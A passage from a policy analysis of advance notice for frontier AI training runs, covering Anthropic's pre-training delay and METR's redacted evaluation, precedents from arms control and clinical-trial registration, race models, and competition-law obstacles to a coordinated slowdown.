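Other figures suggest a smaller sacrifice. If Anthropic is improving its models at twice its earlier pace, a year with six full weeks lost would leave 46 weeks, which would bring as much progress as 92 weeks used to. It would probably lose less than six weeks, because post-training, research and the use of existing models can all continue while pre-training waits. The company also had several finished models to work with. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* describes three unreleased models whose training ended in July, between August and September, and between September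 and October. At least one of those runs was therefore still going or had only just ended on 12 September, when Amodei called for the industry to slow down.

That is consistent with Anthropic's own standard, since Amodei had said that pacing did not mean halting training. But the case shows that outsiders can learn little from a delayed start unless they also know what the company was doing with its chips in the meantime.

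Outsiders can't confirm the delay either, because Anthropic had not published the November start date before it announced the change. The January date is now public, but Anthropic will extend the delay if it isn't satisfied with its progress on safety and security, and it hasn't said what would satisfy it. If pre-training began quietly in December, only people with access to the company would know.

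If Anthropic's pause on general releases began after its releases of 9 November, it had lasted at most three weeks when Amodei described it. Scripps News notes that Anthropic had kept updating its top models in the preceding months.

Anthropic's shares, listed only eleven days earlier, closed 15.9% higher on the day of the announcement, according to WPXI. One day's trading is weak evidence, particularly for a new and volatile stock, but it does not support the fear that any visible restraint would drive away a developer's investors.

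### What METR could see at Anthropic

Anthropic's embedded evaluators began work in October. Global Security Mag's *Anthropic grants independent researchers employee-level access to assess AI risks* reports that the team consists of six METR researchers. Jacob Krell of the security firm Suzu Labs says in the article that six people cannot audit a frontier developer and would spend most of their time keeping up with the documents. Krell sells security services, but his point about scale is fair because large banks have whole teams of resident examiners. If thezvi is right, the six may also see less than an employee would.

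A separate METR project, which started before Amodei made his commitment, gives a better idea of what outsiders can learn. From 12 August to 29 October, METR investigated how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's own research. According to extracts reproduced in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (thezvi), METR saw test scores for internal models, training compute figures, staff surveys and documents about autonomous research. It also conducted about 15 interviews, within an agreed scope that excluded particularly sensitive topics. Anthropic withheld relevant information in a few cases. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) points out that METR neither asked for nor received access to the unreleased models themselves.

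The public evidence for METR's estimate that the pace of progress had roughly doubled is a combined score from many benchmarks, which had risen since October 2025 at 1.9 times its earlier rate (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8). That interval reflects only the uncertainty in each model's score. According to Brinsa, the estimate ranged from 1.1 to 2.9 under other assumptions about task difficulty, and most of those assumptions fitted the data about equally well. METR was confident that faster growth in training computation did not explain the change.

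A register that recorded only computation would have missed the main cause of the acceleration, which was that Anthropic was getting more out of its research rather than simply training on more chips.

Readers have to take much of this on trust. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) explains that Anthropic redacted most of the key evidence, and it sets out the terms. Anthropic could remove any non-public information, but METR could say that a redaction existed and whether a finding depended on it. METR could also freely share its highest-level conclusions about risk, and it published a table of the important evidence it could and could not discuss.

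Anthropic said its redactions were meant to remove confidential information that could speed up other developers. Sam McCandlish, a co-founder who leads much of its safety work, accepted that the redactions make METR's work harder to check, but he argued that the details would have shown others how to go faster. ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026) prints his full reply. He also said that many of METR's conclusions matched his own.

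In METR's pilot assessment earlier in the year, four companies let METR report, with few important redactions, on whether their agents might misbehave. Anthropic cut far more from a report about the speed of its research, which is what competitors in a race would most want to know. Rivals might have to accept an evaluator's conclusion without seeing the evidence, and would then need strong reasons to trust the evaluator.

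METR also compared Anthropic's public and private statements. In its public risk report of August, Anthropic said that AI was making its research much faster, "but not yet by a factor of 2". Brinsa reports that in the private version, Anthropic put its central estimate just below two and said the true figure could plausibly be higher, although it thought the estimate was more likely to be too high than too low. METR calculated a factor of 1.97 from one of the indicators in the private report.

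The difference matters because Anthropic's safety policy contains an early warning threshold for this kind of acceleration. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agrees with Anthropic that the catastrophic risk from the company's mid-July models was low, but considers it plausible that those models had already crossed the threshold. Ajeya Cotra, who works at METR, went further and read her colleagues' report as showing that Anthropic had crossed the policy's threshold for dramatic acceleration.

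Anthropic's public statement was defensible, since 1.97 is less than two, but it was misleading because the measurement was far too uncertain to show whether the true figure was above or below two. If an estimate could reasonably be 1.5 or 2.8, a developer can always claim to be just below the threshold, which makes a numerical threshold harder to check than it looks. An agreement could prevent this by treating a threshold as crossed once the upper end of the estimate passes it, although that would stop some developers too early.

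METR (2026) made a similar criticism in May, when it judged that the corresponding section of Anthropic's February risk report did not adequately support its conclusion, partly because the company had relied on a small staff survey with coarse questions. Anthropic then gave METR much more data for the next review. The outside check seems to have improved the evidence, even though Anthropic still controlled what the public could see.

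The timing was less satisfactory. METR published its findings on 5 November, three to four months after the first of the three unreleased models finished training. By the earlier calculation for Northgate, a detection lag that long would still deter cheating when r is 0.1, but not when r is 0.3. Embedded evaluators could report much sooner, if their agreement with the company lets them.

### Did dated, checkable promises fare better?

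| Promise | Deadline | Outside check | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| Seoul signatories: publish a safety policy | February 2025 | Anyone can look | 12 of 20 by December 2025 |
| xAI: publish a revised policy | 10 May 2025 | Anyone can look | Published 102 days late |
| Google: report on each significant new model | None stated | Anyone can look | Gemini 2.5 Pro's card came 22 days after first release |
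| Developers at Bletchley Park: government testing before release | None | Government testers | Uneven in early 2024, better later, still voluntary |
| Anthropic: pause if safety measures fall behind | When the condition is met | Limited | Weakened in February 2026 |
| OpenAI: pause work with its most capable models | Until it is confident in new safeguards | None announced | In force in late September 2026; unclear since |
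| Anthropic: admit embedded evaluators | None | The evaluators themselves | Six researchers by October 2026; probably less than full access |
| Anthropic: start pre-training no earlier than January | January 2027 | Embedded evaluators, if the company lets them report | Not yet due |

Companies did not reliably keep promises that had deadlines. Eight Seoul signatories were still missing from METR's list ten months after the deadline, and xAI missed a deadline it had set for itself. Anthropic, by contrast, made a promise with no deadline and admitted evaluators within about five weeks, though critics dispute how fully it has kept its word.

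Dates made it easier to establish that a developer had broken a promise. Anyone could see that xAI's policy was late without having to interpret it, whereas people still disagree about whether developers broke any promise to the British government. Public criticism may also have prompted xAI and Google to publish eventually, although both had said they would.

The comparison includes too few cases to support a success rate, and the promises differ in difficulty as well as precision. A few people can write a policy document in some weeks, while a pause can make a developer lose its lead. Companies may attach dates mainly to promises they expect to be easy to keep, which would make dated promises look better than they are. No promise in the table has a fixed date, is hard to keep and has already been independently checked. Anthropic's January start could become the first, if its evaluators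 are free to say when pre-training began.

A registration notice would take little effort to file and would have a clear deadline, so the Seoul policies may be the best comparison. Compliance with them was high among the leading American companies and uneven elsewhere. Everyone knew which twenty companies owed a policy, so it was easy to see which policies were missing. But a register would not show that an undeclared training run was missing.

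## Have advance-notice rules worked in other fields?

Governments have agreed to notify one another of nuclear plants, military exercises, warships and missile movements, and medical researchers have to register clinical trials. Some of these rules are decades old, so they have a record that AI registration lacks. The rules worked best where outsiders could detect a breach without the offender's help and someone could then withhold what the offender wanted.

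### Nuclear plants: notice when the decision is made

The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) inspects nuclear sites to check that governments are not diverting material to weapons. It needs to know about new plants well in advance to plan its inspections. The 1976 version of a clause called Code 3.1 normally required governments to give notice at least 180 days before a plant first received nuclear material. That left the agency too little time to prepare, according to the Carnegie Endowment (2009), so the IAEA rewrote the clause in the early 1990s. Governments now have to report a plant as soon as they decide to build it.

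Iran accepted the new version in February 2003, shortly after the discovery of its secret uranium enrichment plant at Natanz. Enrichment can produce either reactor fuel or bomb material. In March 2007 Iran announced that it was returning to the old version. On 21 September 2009 it told the IAEA that it was building a second enrichment plant, inside a mountain at Fordow. Four days later the American, British and French leaders revealed that their intelligence services already knew about the site. No nuclear material had arrived yet, so Iran was early under the 180-day rule but about two years late under the newer one, even by its own account of when construction began.

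The IAEA maintains that no government can drop the newer clause on its own. The UN Security Council also told Iran to apply it, in resolutions between 2006 and 2010, but Iran disregarded most of the resolutions' demands, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Iran's Nuclear Program*. Iran later applied the clause under the 2015 nuclear deal, which gave it relief from sanctions. It stopped in February 2021, after the United States had left the deal and restored sanctions. FDD (2024), a Washington think tank that favours a hard line on Iran, reports that in December 2023 the IAEA saw on satellite images that Iran had broken ground for a new reactor.

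Iran's compliance with Code 3.1 changed more with the sanctions than with the text of the rule. Iran could still dispute the rule because Code 3.1 belongs to technical arrangements that parliaments don't have to ratify. An AI treaty that left registration to an annex would invite the same dispute.

Advance notice also matters at plants that inspectors already know about. In January 2023, IAEA inspectors made an unannounced visit to Iran's Fordow plant and found that two groups of centrifuges, the machines that enrich uranium, were connected in a way Iran had not declared. According to the conflict-research organisation Crisis Group, the United States, Britain, France and Germany objected that without notice of such changes, the IAEA could not be sure of detecting a violation in time.

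The IAEA decides how often to inspect nuclear material based on how quickly someone could turn it into a weapon. It usually aims for monthly checks of highly enriched uranium and separated plutonium, which would take days or weeks to convert, quarterly checks of the plutonium in spent fuel, and yearly checks of low-enriched uranium. Visiting data centres more often if they have more computing capacity would follow the same principle. However, a schedule only works if inspectors can get in. After Israel and the United States bombed Iranian nuclear sites in June 2025, the agency lost access to much of Iran's uranium, and the IAEA (2025) reported that its check of the highly enriched stock was overdue.

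AI inspectors would have a harder job than nuclear inspectors. The IAEA knows roughly how much uranium a bomb needs, and its inspectors can weigh what a plant holds. Nobody knows how much computation would give a developer a decisive lead, and a developer can copy a finished model without anything going missing. Enrichment plants also take years to build. Fordow became public about two years before it started to enrich uranium, whereas Northgate could train Heron in five months. A rule triggered by the decision to build would therefore suit AI data centres better than training runs, because Northgate would have to arrange land, electricity and 100,000 chips long before its notice on day −30.

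### Military exercises: just under the threshold

The Vienna Document is an agreement among the countries of the Organization for Security and Co-operation in Europe (OSCE), meant to keep governments from confusing military exercises with attacks. Under the 2011 version, a government gives at least 42 days' notice of an exercise with 9,000 or more troops and invites observers if there are 13,000 or more, according to the European Leadership Network's *Not so quiet on the western front*. The Arms Control Association's *The Vienna Document* adds that governments submit a calendar of the next year's exercises by 15 November and accept up to three inspections a year on their territory.

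In July 2011, before the worst of the disputes, the official who coordinated work on the document judged in the OSCE Yearbook that governments were implementing it to a high level. The official had an interest in a favorable assessment.

Russia avoided having to invite observers to Zapad 2017, a large exercise with Belarus, by declaring 12,700 troops, 300 below the threshold of 13,000. The Strategist's *Zapad 2017* estimates from public information that about 48,000 took part, nearly four times as many. The previous Zapad, in 2013, involved more than 75,000, according to the Jamestown Foundation's *Russia's Zapad 2013* (2015). RUSI's *Zapad-2017* notes that Moscow had always claimed to be below the threshold since at least 2009. Observers receive briefings, talk to individual soldiers and fly over the exercise, so a government with something to hide has good reason to stay under the threshold.

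Russia may not have broken the letter of the rule each time. The thresholds apply to land forces under a "single operational command", and the European Leadership Network points out that a government can divide one large exercise into several smaller ones. Outside estimates combine the smaller exercises that official figures count separately.

A second loophole is for snap exercises, which test whether troops can respond to a sudden order. Six weeks' notice would spoil the test, so governments don't have to announce these exercises until the troops start moving, according to SIPRI, a Swedish institute that studies arms and conflict. The Strategist reports that Russia held 43 snap exercises between 2013 and 2017, some with up to 100,000 troops.

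ECFR's *Rehearsals for war* describes a Russian military exercise from February and March 2014, as Russia was seizing Crimea. Russia announced that 150,000 troops were taking part but said that only 38,000 counted under the Vienna Document, because the rest were supposedly beyond the Urals. It declared the exercise over after three days, just before it would have had to invite observers, and left troops near the Ukrainian border on the pretext that each unit was now holding its own exercise.

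Early in 2022, Russian officials insisted that an exercise in Belarus was also within the Vienna Document's limits, as The National Interest's *Russia Claims Its Military Drills Don't Violate the Vienna Document* reported. On 24 February, Russian forces invaded Ukraine, some of them from Belarus. Other governments had noticed the build-up early and had tried to use the document's procedure for raising concerns in April and December 2021, but the document contains no penalty that might have changed Russia's plans. Even PIR Center (2022), a Russian think tank, listed more openness about snap exercises among the ways Russia could answer Western concerns.

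A compute threshold would encourage the same behaviour. Under a threshold of 10²⁶ FLOP, Northgate could present Heron's 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP as six projects of 0.83 × 10²⁶ each, perhaps in different subsidiaries, and combine the results later. To prevent this, a registry would have to add up the compute used for related work across subsidiaries and sites. If it allowed developers to start urgent runs without notice, it would also need to limit the size and frequency of those runs.

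A developer that split a training run to avoid giving notice would be harder to catch than an army that split a military exercise. Satellites and passers-by can photograph tens of thousands of soldiers travelling by rail and road, but only the developer's staff would know that several smaller jobs were training the same model. The developer would also keep the model after training, whereas soldiers normally go home after an exercise.

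### Warships: an honest list with false sizes

Naval powers in the 1930s sent advance notice directly to their rivals, which almost no AI rule requires. The United States, Britain and France signed the Second London Naval Treaty on 25 March 1936. The purposes stated in its preamble were to limit naval armament and to exchange information about construction (*Treaty for the Limitation of Naval Armament*, National Library of New Zealand, 1936). Each government told the others every year what it planned to build. At least four months before laying a ship's keel, it also sent them details of the ship, including its displacement (weight), dimensions, speed and guns.

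The treaty limited the size of each type of ship and the calibre of its guns, but not the number of ships. Japan and Italy had not signed. In *Statement by the Honorable Norman H. Davis*, Davis (1936) called their absence and the lack of any reduction in total tonnage regrettable but unavoidable. He had led the American delegation and was asking senators to ratify the treaty, so he had good reason to present its gaps that way.

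The treaty did not provide for inspectors. Foreign naval attachés and intelligence services could count ships fairly well, because a battleship spends years in a shipyard, but they could not weigh them. Germany agreed in an *Exchange of notes between the United Kingdom and Germany* (1935) to keep its fleet to 35% of the British one, and in 1937 it accepted a similar exchange of information. It took advantage of the lack of inspections to understate the tonnage of its ships. It declared the battleship *Bismarck* at 35,000 tons, the treaty limit, but built it at nearly 42,000, and it declared the smaller *Scharnhorst* at 26,000 tons when the real figure was around 32,000. British officials largely accepted the declared figures until the war.

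The German battleship *Bismarck* was almost a fifth heavier than declared. If Northgate understated Heron's run by the same proportion, it could hide about 10²⁶ FLOP, enough to train another model at the American reporting threshold. The other parties to an AI agreement would find this hard to detect. Satellites can show a data centre, but the computation inside is hard to judge from a distance, just as naval attachés could see a ship's hull but not easily judge the thickness of its armour.

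The treaty worked better when a country refused to answer than when it lied. In early 1938, the signatories asked Japan whether it was building battleships above the limit, and Japan refused to answer. They had no proof, but treated the refusal as reason enough to raise their own limit from 35,000 to 45,000 tons that June. They were right to suspect Japan, which was building *Yamato*, a battleship of well over 60,000 tons. Baker and colleagues similarly suggest that an AI agreement count refusals to cooperate with inspectors as violations.

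The duty to give notice could also continue after the limits broke down. A government that used the treaty's escape clauses to change its building programme had to tell the others promptly what it would change. It could start building without the usual delay, but it still had to send the particulars before laying a keel. In a protocol published by the National Library of New Zealand (1936), the delegates said they hoped advance notification would continue after the treaty expired. An AI agreement could similarly keep registration in force after a pause collapsed, when each side would most need to know how fast the other was moving.

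The signatories had far more time to respond than AI developers would. *Bismarck* took four years to build, so rivals who learned of a violation halfway through could still design a ship to counter it.

### Strategic weapons: what inspectors see that satellites can't

New START, a treaty between the United States and Russia, took effect in February 2011. According to Good Authority's *As New START expires, what’s next?*, it limited each side to 1,550 nuclear warheads on 700 deployed missiles and heavy bombers, and to 800 deployed and non-deployed launchers and bombers. The two governments kept a shared database of the numbers, types and locations of these weapons, updated it by notifying each other of changes, and sent inspectors to confirm the entries, according to the Arms Control Association's *New START at a Glance*.

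Some notifications came in advance, such as Russia's 48-hour notice that a new long-range missile was leaving its factory. Many others reported a change within a few days of it happening. Over twelve years, the two sides exchanged more than 25,000 notifications. Each side could also carry out up to 18 inspections a year at short notice. On some visits, inspectors chose a missile, counted its warheads and compared the number with what the base had declared. The notifications gave inspectors something definite to check, and because inspectors chose the missile, a false declaration at any base risked being caught.

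The United States found Russia in compliance with New START every year until its January 2023 report. Inspections had stopped in March 2020 because of the pandemic, and Russia had since refused to resume them. In February 2023, during its war in Ukraine, Russia suspended the treaty. It stopped exchanging data and notifications, and the United States did the same in response, according to the Federation of American Scientists' *The Aftermath*.

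Everybody could see immediately that the notices had stopped, but it was much harder to tell whether Russia was also exceeding the limits. The US can use satellites to count missile silos and submarines, but not the warheads under a missile's nose cone. Although US officials detected no breakout, they said in three consecutive annual reports that without inspections they couldn't confirm that Russia had stayed within the warhead limit throughout the year, according to NTI, a nonprofit that works on nuclear risks. In the report for 2024, they said Russia might have exceeded the limit by a small number of warheads during parts of the year.

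The New START treaty expired in February 2026. Vladimir Putin had proposed that both sides informally observe its limits for another year, but Donald Trump declined, Good Authority reports. Later that month, a senior State Department official said he knew of no "gentlemen's agreement" to keep to them, according to the Libertarian Institute's *US Official Says No ‘Gentlemen’s Agreement’ with Russia to Continue Compliance* (2026). In testimony reported in the Arms Control Association's *New START Expires As U.S. Urges ‘Modernized’ Treaty*, Rose Gottemoeller, who led the American negotiating team, warned that if the United States began to expand its arsenal, Russia could get ahead by loading more warheads onto its existing missiles. Stored warheads pose the same problem as chips held idle during an AI pause.

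New START probably has the best record of the agreements between governments, but each side could punish the other only by withholding its own information, which was fair but left both sides knowing less. The treaty could also tolerate small errors, because a few extra warheads would not have let either side win a nuclear war. In an AI race, a modest secret lead might be enough to win, so the parties would need more certainty than New START provided.

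### Clinical trials: a rule with a gatekeeper and a rule without one

Medicine's rule for registering clinical trials is the advance-notice rule most like a registry of training runs, because it covers competing companies and its records are public. Researchers used to publish trials with good results and leave many others unpublished, which made treatments look better than they were. If a trial is on a public register from the start, anyone can see when its results are missing.

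In 2004, a group of leading medical journals announced that they would stop publishing unregistered trials. Trials that started enrolling patients after 1 July 2005 had to be registered before the first patient joined, and those already under way had until 13 September. US law already required companies to register certain trials, but in mid-2004 they had registered only 66% of those, according to *Number of Clinical Trial Registrations Increases*. The journals could easily carry out their threat, and it achieved more than the law had. Between May and October 2005, the number of trials on ClinicalTrials.gov, the main American register, rose by 73%, from 13,153 to 22,714.

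Getting trials registered on time took longer. *Analysis of non-prospective trial registration in clinical trials submitted to The BMJ* cites a review in which only 3% of trials in 2009 and 21% in 2013 were registered before the first patient enrolled. More recent studies found rates of 59% in rheumatology and 69% among Swiss trials.

The rule seems to have worked better in journals that applied it more strictly. *Trial Registration Numbers Are Underreported in Biomedical Publications* looked at articles from November 2010. In the journals that had made the rule, 38 of 39 trial reports gave a registration number. In other journals that said they followed it, only 95 of 190 did. *Investigation of trial registration as part of a research integrity assessment* found a similar gap for COVID-19 trials. In journals that complied with the rule, 69% of the trials had registered in advance, compared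 with 26% in other journals. Some of the gap may exist because careful researchers prefer stricter journals.

Drug regulators are gatekeepers too. *Registration, results reporting, and publication bias of clinical trials supporting FDA approval* examined the trials behind neuropsychiatric drugs approved by the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA). A 2007 law extended the duty to register trials and added a duty to report their results. Of the trials from before the law applied, 64% were on the register and 10% had results reported on it. All 41 later trials were registered and had reported results. Their sponsors could not get FDA approval without showing the agency their trials.

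Compliance was much worse across all the trials the same law covers. Sponsors have to post results within a year of a trial's main completion date, and the FDA can fine them more than $10,000 a day. DeVito, Bacon and Goldacre checked all 4,209 trials they could identify as due by September 2019 (*Compliance With Legal Requirement To Report Clinical Trial Results On ClinicalTrials.gov*). Sponsors had posted results on time for 41% of the trials, and for 64% when late reports are included. Fines for the 1,523 trials with missing results could have totaled more than $15 million a day, but DeVito and colleagues found no sign that the FDA had taken any action.

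In March 2026, the FDA estimated that 29.6% of the trials very likely to fall under the law still had no results on the register, and it sent reminders to more than 2,200 companies and researchers (FDA, 2026). By then it had issued eight formal notices of noncompliance and no fines, according to *FDA prods more than 2,200 companies and universities over missing clinical trial* (2026) by TranspariMED, a campaign for open trial results. The earliest notice on the FDA's *ClinicalTrials.gov* list dates from April 2021, more than 13 years after Congress passed the law. Russo's *FDA issues noncompliance letters to 2 biotechs over lack of trial data* (2026) reports that two more companies received letters in October 2026.

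The few formal notices seem to have worked. UAEM, a campaign group that wants the FDA to impose fines, says they usually led sponsors to comply. But sponsors who break the rule can expect never to receive one. TranspariMED blames the wording of the law, under which officials must study each trial's file to decide whether the duty applies. A compute threshold would make that decision simpler, as long as developers could not split their runs to stay below it.

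Neglect probably explains many of the missing trial results. Sponsors with many registered trials were far more likely to comply, and companies did better than universities. The US government's own trials did worst, with 31% reported on time. Frontier AI developers are few and large and have plenty of lawyers, so they should find it easy to file a notice. Government AI programmes might do worse, even if they don't intend to cheat.

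Outsiders could measure all this because the trials were already in the register. The Bennett Institute at Oxford tracks overdue results in *Who's sharing their clinical trial results?* because, it says, the FDA does not do so publicly. The same method would catch a developer that registered Heron and never filed its later reports, but it would not catch an undeclared run.

A registry would also have to guard against later edits. *Trials that turn from retrospectively registered to prospectively registered* used the register's saved history to study trials that had registered late but whose current records made them appear to have registered on time. For training runs, the registry could record when each notice arrived and keep all earlier versions. American law lets sponsors register trials up to 21 days after the first patient joins, as *Registration and reporting of clinical trials affiliated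 with California universities* notes. A registry for training runs should not copy this grace period, because a developer with a million chips could finish a run the size of Heron before its notice was due.

### What made the difference

| Regime | When notice was due | What others could see for themselves | What a violator stood to lose |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nuclear plants | On the decision to build | Construction, from satellites; activity inside, from inspections | Sanctions relief, at times |
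| Military exercises | 42 days ahead, or at the start of a snap exercise | Troop movements | Little |
| Warships | At least four months before the keel | The number of ships, but not their true size | The others' restraint |
| New START | From 48 hours ahead to a few days after | Launchers; warheads only through inspections | The other side's information |
| Clinical trials: journals' rule | Before the first patient | Missing registration numbers | Publication in a leading journal |
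| Clinical trials: results under US law | A year after the main completion date | Overdue results | A fine in theory |

Requiring early notice helped only when someone could enforce the requirement. Under the newer version of Code 3.1, Iran was in violation over Fordow years before the plant could enrich uranium, but foreign intelligence services exposed the site. Iran complied with the clause mainly when it received something in return.

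Independent detection worked for large outdoor things, such as mountain tunnels and troop trains. It failed for armour and warheads, which outsiders could not examine without permission. A training run is partly detectable, because the data centre is visible but the computation inside it is hidden. Detection alone also did little to change behaviour. For example, Russia's neighbours knew that its exercises were larger than declared, and anyone could list the clinical trials with overdue results.

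The journals had the most effect on behaviour because they controlled publication, which researchers wanted, and could refuse it while losing almost nothing themselves. They didn't need to prove bad intentions or win a court case. The evidence is limited because it comes from a handful of regimes with very different purposes, and the one with a strong gatekeeper also had the lowest stakes. None of the agreements between rival governments had a gatekeeper that both sides accepted.

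A gatekeeper for AI would have to act before training, because a frontier developer can benefit from using Heron internally without approval from a journal or regulator. The makers of advanced chips could be that gatekeeper, in line with Belfield's proposal to make access to chips conditional on compliance. A law could forbid them to deliver a large order unless the buyer supplied a registry number for the site and the planned runs, much as a journal editor asks for a trial's registration number. Cloud providers could ask for the same number before renting out a large cluster. But chip makers and cloud companies earn money from every sale they approve, while a journal that rejects a paper has plenty of others to print, so the law would need separate penalties for companies that supply an unregistered run. The rule also would not affect the chips that Northgate already owns.

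## Could advance notice speed up the race, break competition law or favour foreign rivals?

A public notice of Heron would give Southmere 325 more days of warning than a public release would. Southmere could use that time to check that Northgate was keeping its promises or to speed up its own AI development.

### A rival that learns it is behind

*Racing to the precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models the danger that information makes a race more reckless. Several teams compete to build the first transformative AI. Each team has a random capability c between 0 and μ, and chooses a safety level s between 0 and 1. The team with the highest c − s wins, so a weaker team can catch up by cutting safety. The winner's AI then causes a disaster with probability 1 − s. Each team values its own safe victory at 1, a rival's safe victory at 1 − e, and a disaster at 0, where e is the "enmity"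 between teams.

Suppose two teams know each other's capabilities, and the leader is ahead by Δ. If the leader chooses safety level s, the laggard can win only by going below s − Δ. It would rather do that than lose if s − Δ is greater than (1 − e)s, so the leader has to keep s at or below Δ/e to stay ahead. With e = 0.5, a leader ahead by 0.5 can be fully safe, but one ahead by 0.1 has to reduce its safety level to 0.2, which means an 80% chance of disaster.

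*Racing to the precipice* concludes that the danger grows as teams learn more about each other's capabilities. Solving its model for two teams with e = 0.5 gives more mixed results.

| What each team knows | Chance of disaster if μ = 1 | Chance of disaster if μ = 3 |
|---|---|---|
| Neither capability | 0% | 0% |
| Only its own capability | 56% | 8% |
| Both capabilities | 42% | 16% |

*A higher μ means that capability matters more and cutting safety matters less.*

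Real developers already know roughly how capable they are, so a public registry would move them from the table's second row, where each team knows only its own capability, to the third, where capabilities are public. That lowers the risk in one column and doubles it in the other. A team that doesn't know its rival's capability has to allow for a close race even when it is far ahead. Once both capabilities are public, a clear leader has less reason to cut safety, but two nearly equal teams cut it drastically.

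*Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races* (Emery-Xu, Park and Trager, 2023) found the same two effects in a model of states racing for a dangerous military technology. States that discover they are far apart compete less, while states that discover they are close take more risks. Public information was safer than private information overall, except in highly decisive races, where a small lead in performance makes victory much more likely. Many people expect the end of an AI race to be highly decisive, so advance notice could reduce competition early on and speed up the race near the end.

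In both models, however, the competitors have no agreement with each other. If Northgate and Southmere have accepted a common ceiling, Southmere mainly learns from a notice that Heron will stay below it, which removes a reason to hurry. The information hazard is more serious when a registry shares each competitor's plans with the others but doesn't limit what they may do.

Secrecy can also speed up a race, because people may overestimate their rivals. In the late 1950s, many American politicians believed that the Soviet Union was far ahead in long-range missiles. By September 1961, US intelligence had used satellite photographs to help reduce its estimate to between 10 and 25 Soviet launchers. The United States still deployed 1,000 Minuteman missiles, so reassuring information doesn't always end a build-up.

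### Who should receive the notice?

The risk depends on who sees the notice and when. In the table's example, Northgate files on day −30 and starts training on day 0.

| Form of notice | What Southmere learns | Effect on deterrence | What could leak |
|---|---|---|---|
| Public at filing | The planned size and dates, on day −30 | Southmere can compare the run with the notice from the start | Northgate's plans |
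| To a regulator only | Nothing before release | Only the regulator can respond | Little, if the regulator's security holds |
| To an inspector, who reports compliance or a breach | Whether the run matches the notice | Depends on how quickly the inspector reports | Little beyond the existence of the run |
| Public after six months | The plans, on day 150 | Soon enough at r = 0.1, too late at r = 0.3 | Old plans |
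| Quarterly totals for the industry | Combined computation | Weak, because no figure belongs to one developer | Almost everything, if there are few developers |

Totals hide little in a small industry. If only Northgate and Southmere file notices, Southmere can subtract its own figure and find Northgate's exactly.

Reporting training runs through an inspector keeps most of the deterrent and reveals the least information. But a rival that distrusts the inspector gains nothing from the inspector's reports, while a public notice lets it check for itself.

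A central registry would also attract spies. The AI Futures Project believes that American AI companies are far from able to keep out a determined foreign government, and a regulator's database might be no safer. One break-in could reveal the site, date and size of every planned run. Data centre sites are hard to hide anyway, but their security arrangements, training data and checkpoint schedules are not public.

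Developers could avoid handing over most of this. Northgate could file its name, the start date and a digital fingerprint of the full notice, then keep the notice on its own premises for an inspector to compare with the fingerprint. It would need to add a long random string to the notice before making the fingerprint, because otherwise a spy could try likely figures until one produced the same fingerprint.

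### When restraint looks like a cartel

Section 1 of the Sherman Act, the main US law against cartels, forbids agreements between competitors that unreasonably restrain trade. According to Holland & Knight, courts condemn some agreements, including price fixing and bare limits on output, without examining their effects. They judge others under the "rule of reason", weighing the benefits to competition against the harm.

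If Northgate and Southmere agreed to delay training or release by three months, customers would have to wait for better products. A court could call that a limit on output and refuse to hear the safety argument. Holland & Knight suggests that a court would treat companies much more favourably if they invested in safety research together but each set their own timetable. That arrangement wouldn't stop either company from racing, though.

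The safety argument might fail even under the rule of reason. In 1978, the National Society of Professional Engineers defended its ban on competitive bidding by arguing that price competition would lead to dangerous structures. The Supreme Court rejected the claim that competition itself was unreasonable and told the engineers to take it to Congress.

A registry would exchange information rather than limit output, and the law treats the two differently. In another case from 1978, *United States v. United States Gypsum*, the Supreme Court said that exchanges of information between competitors are not automatically illegal. But an exchange can still be illegal if it harms competition, and it can be evidence of a secret agreement.

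Until US officials withdrew it in 2023, guidance for the health industry described when they considered it safe for competitors to share data. A third party had to collect the data, the figures had to be more than three months old, and each statistic had to combine figures from at least five providers, with none contributing more than a quarter. A useful notice of a training run would be nearly the opposite, because it would describe one company's future plans. The old, combined figures that worried officials least would be the least useful for exposing a defector.

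Each developer may still decide on its own to slow down. Anthropic can delay a training run, and OpenAI can read about the delay and choose to do the same. The legal danger grows when one company waits on condition that the other does too. But deterrence depends on that condition, because each company has to believe that if it stops holding back, its rival will too.

Advance notice might also help a real cartel, whose members need to know when one of them is cheating. In 1993, the Danish competition authority began publishing the prices that individual firms charged for ready-mixed concrete, hoping to increase competition. The economists Albæk, Møllgaard and Overgaard later found that prices had risen by 15–20% within a year, probably because the firms could now see each other's discounts. A registry could similarly help AI companies coordinate on matters unrelated to safety.

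### The first lawsuit

Four consumers have already sued over the calls for pacing. Stan (2026), in *The AI slowdown pact is now a Sherman Act lawsuit*, reports that they filed *Buist v. Anthropic* in California on 18 September, six days after Amodei's essay. They accuse Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google of agreeing to improve their products more slowly, and they want an injunction and triple damages.

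The plaintiffs rely almost entirely on public statements. Amodei wrote that some safety conversations would need a narrow waiver from competition law. Two days later, Altman said OpenAI would not wait for an exemption, and the next day his policy chief, Chris Lehane, confirmed that the company had been working with Anthropic and Google DeepMind for several weeks. The plaintiffs describe an agreement "proposed in public, accepted in public, and confirmed in public". They don't claim the safety concerns are false.

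The companies have a reasonable defence in the public record, since neither Amodei's essay nor Altman's reply set a joint limit or a date, and Anthropic and Google both released new models that same month. But the plaintiffs could ask a court to make the companies hand over records of their private talks, which may weaken that defence. In late October the two sides were still arguing over whether SpaceXAI could leave the case and go to arbitration (Koenig, 2026, *AI Users Say SpaceXAI Can't Split, Arbitrate Slowdown Suit*). Whatever the result, the suit gives other companies a reason to avoid discussing restraint with competitors.

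### Legal routes to a shared slowdown

The safest approach under competition law is for Congress to require notice. A developer that files because it is legally required to has not made an agreement with its rivals. Congress could also impose a common waiting period, which would be risky for companies to arrange privately, and specify what information the regulator may share with competitors. Companies are generally free to lobby together for such a law. The difficulty is political, since Congress has not passed one.

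Companies could instead ask the Justice Department for clearance through its business-review process, in which a company describes its plans and the department says whether it currently intends to sue. According to Mondaq's *AI Safety Collaboration And Antitrust*, the department is reportedly considering new guidance, and Stanley Woodward, who heads its antitrust division, has offered to meet any frontier developer with a concern. He pointed to a 2014 policy statement that assured companies they could usually share technical information about cyberattacks.

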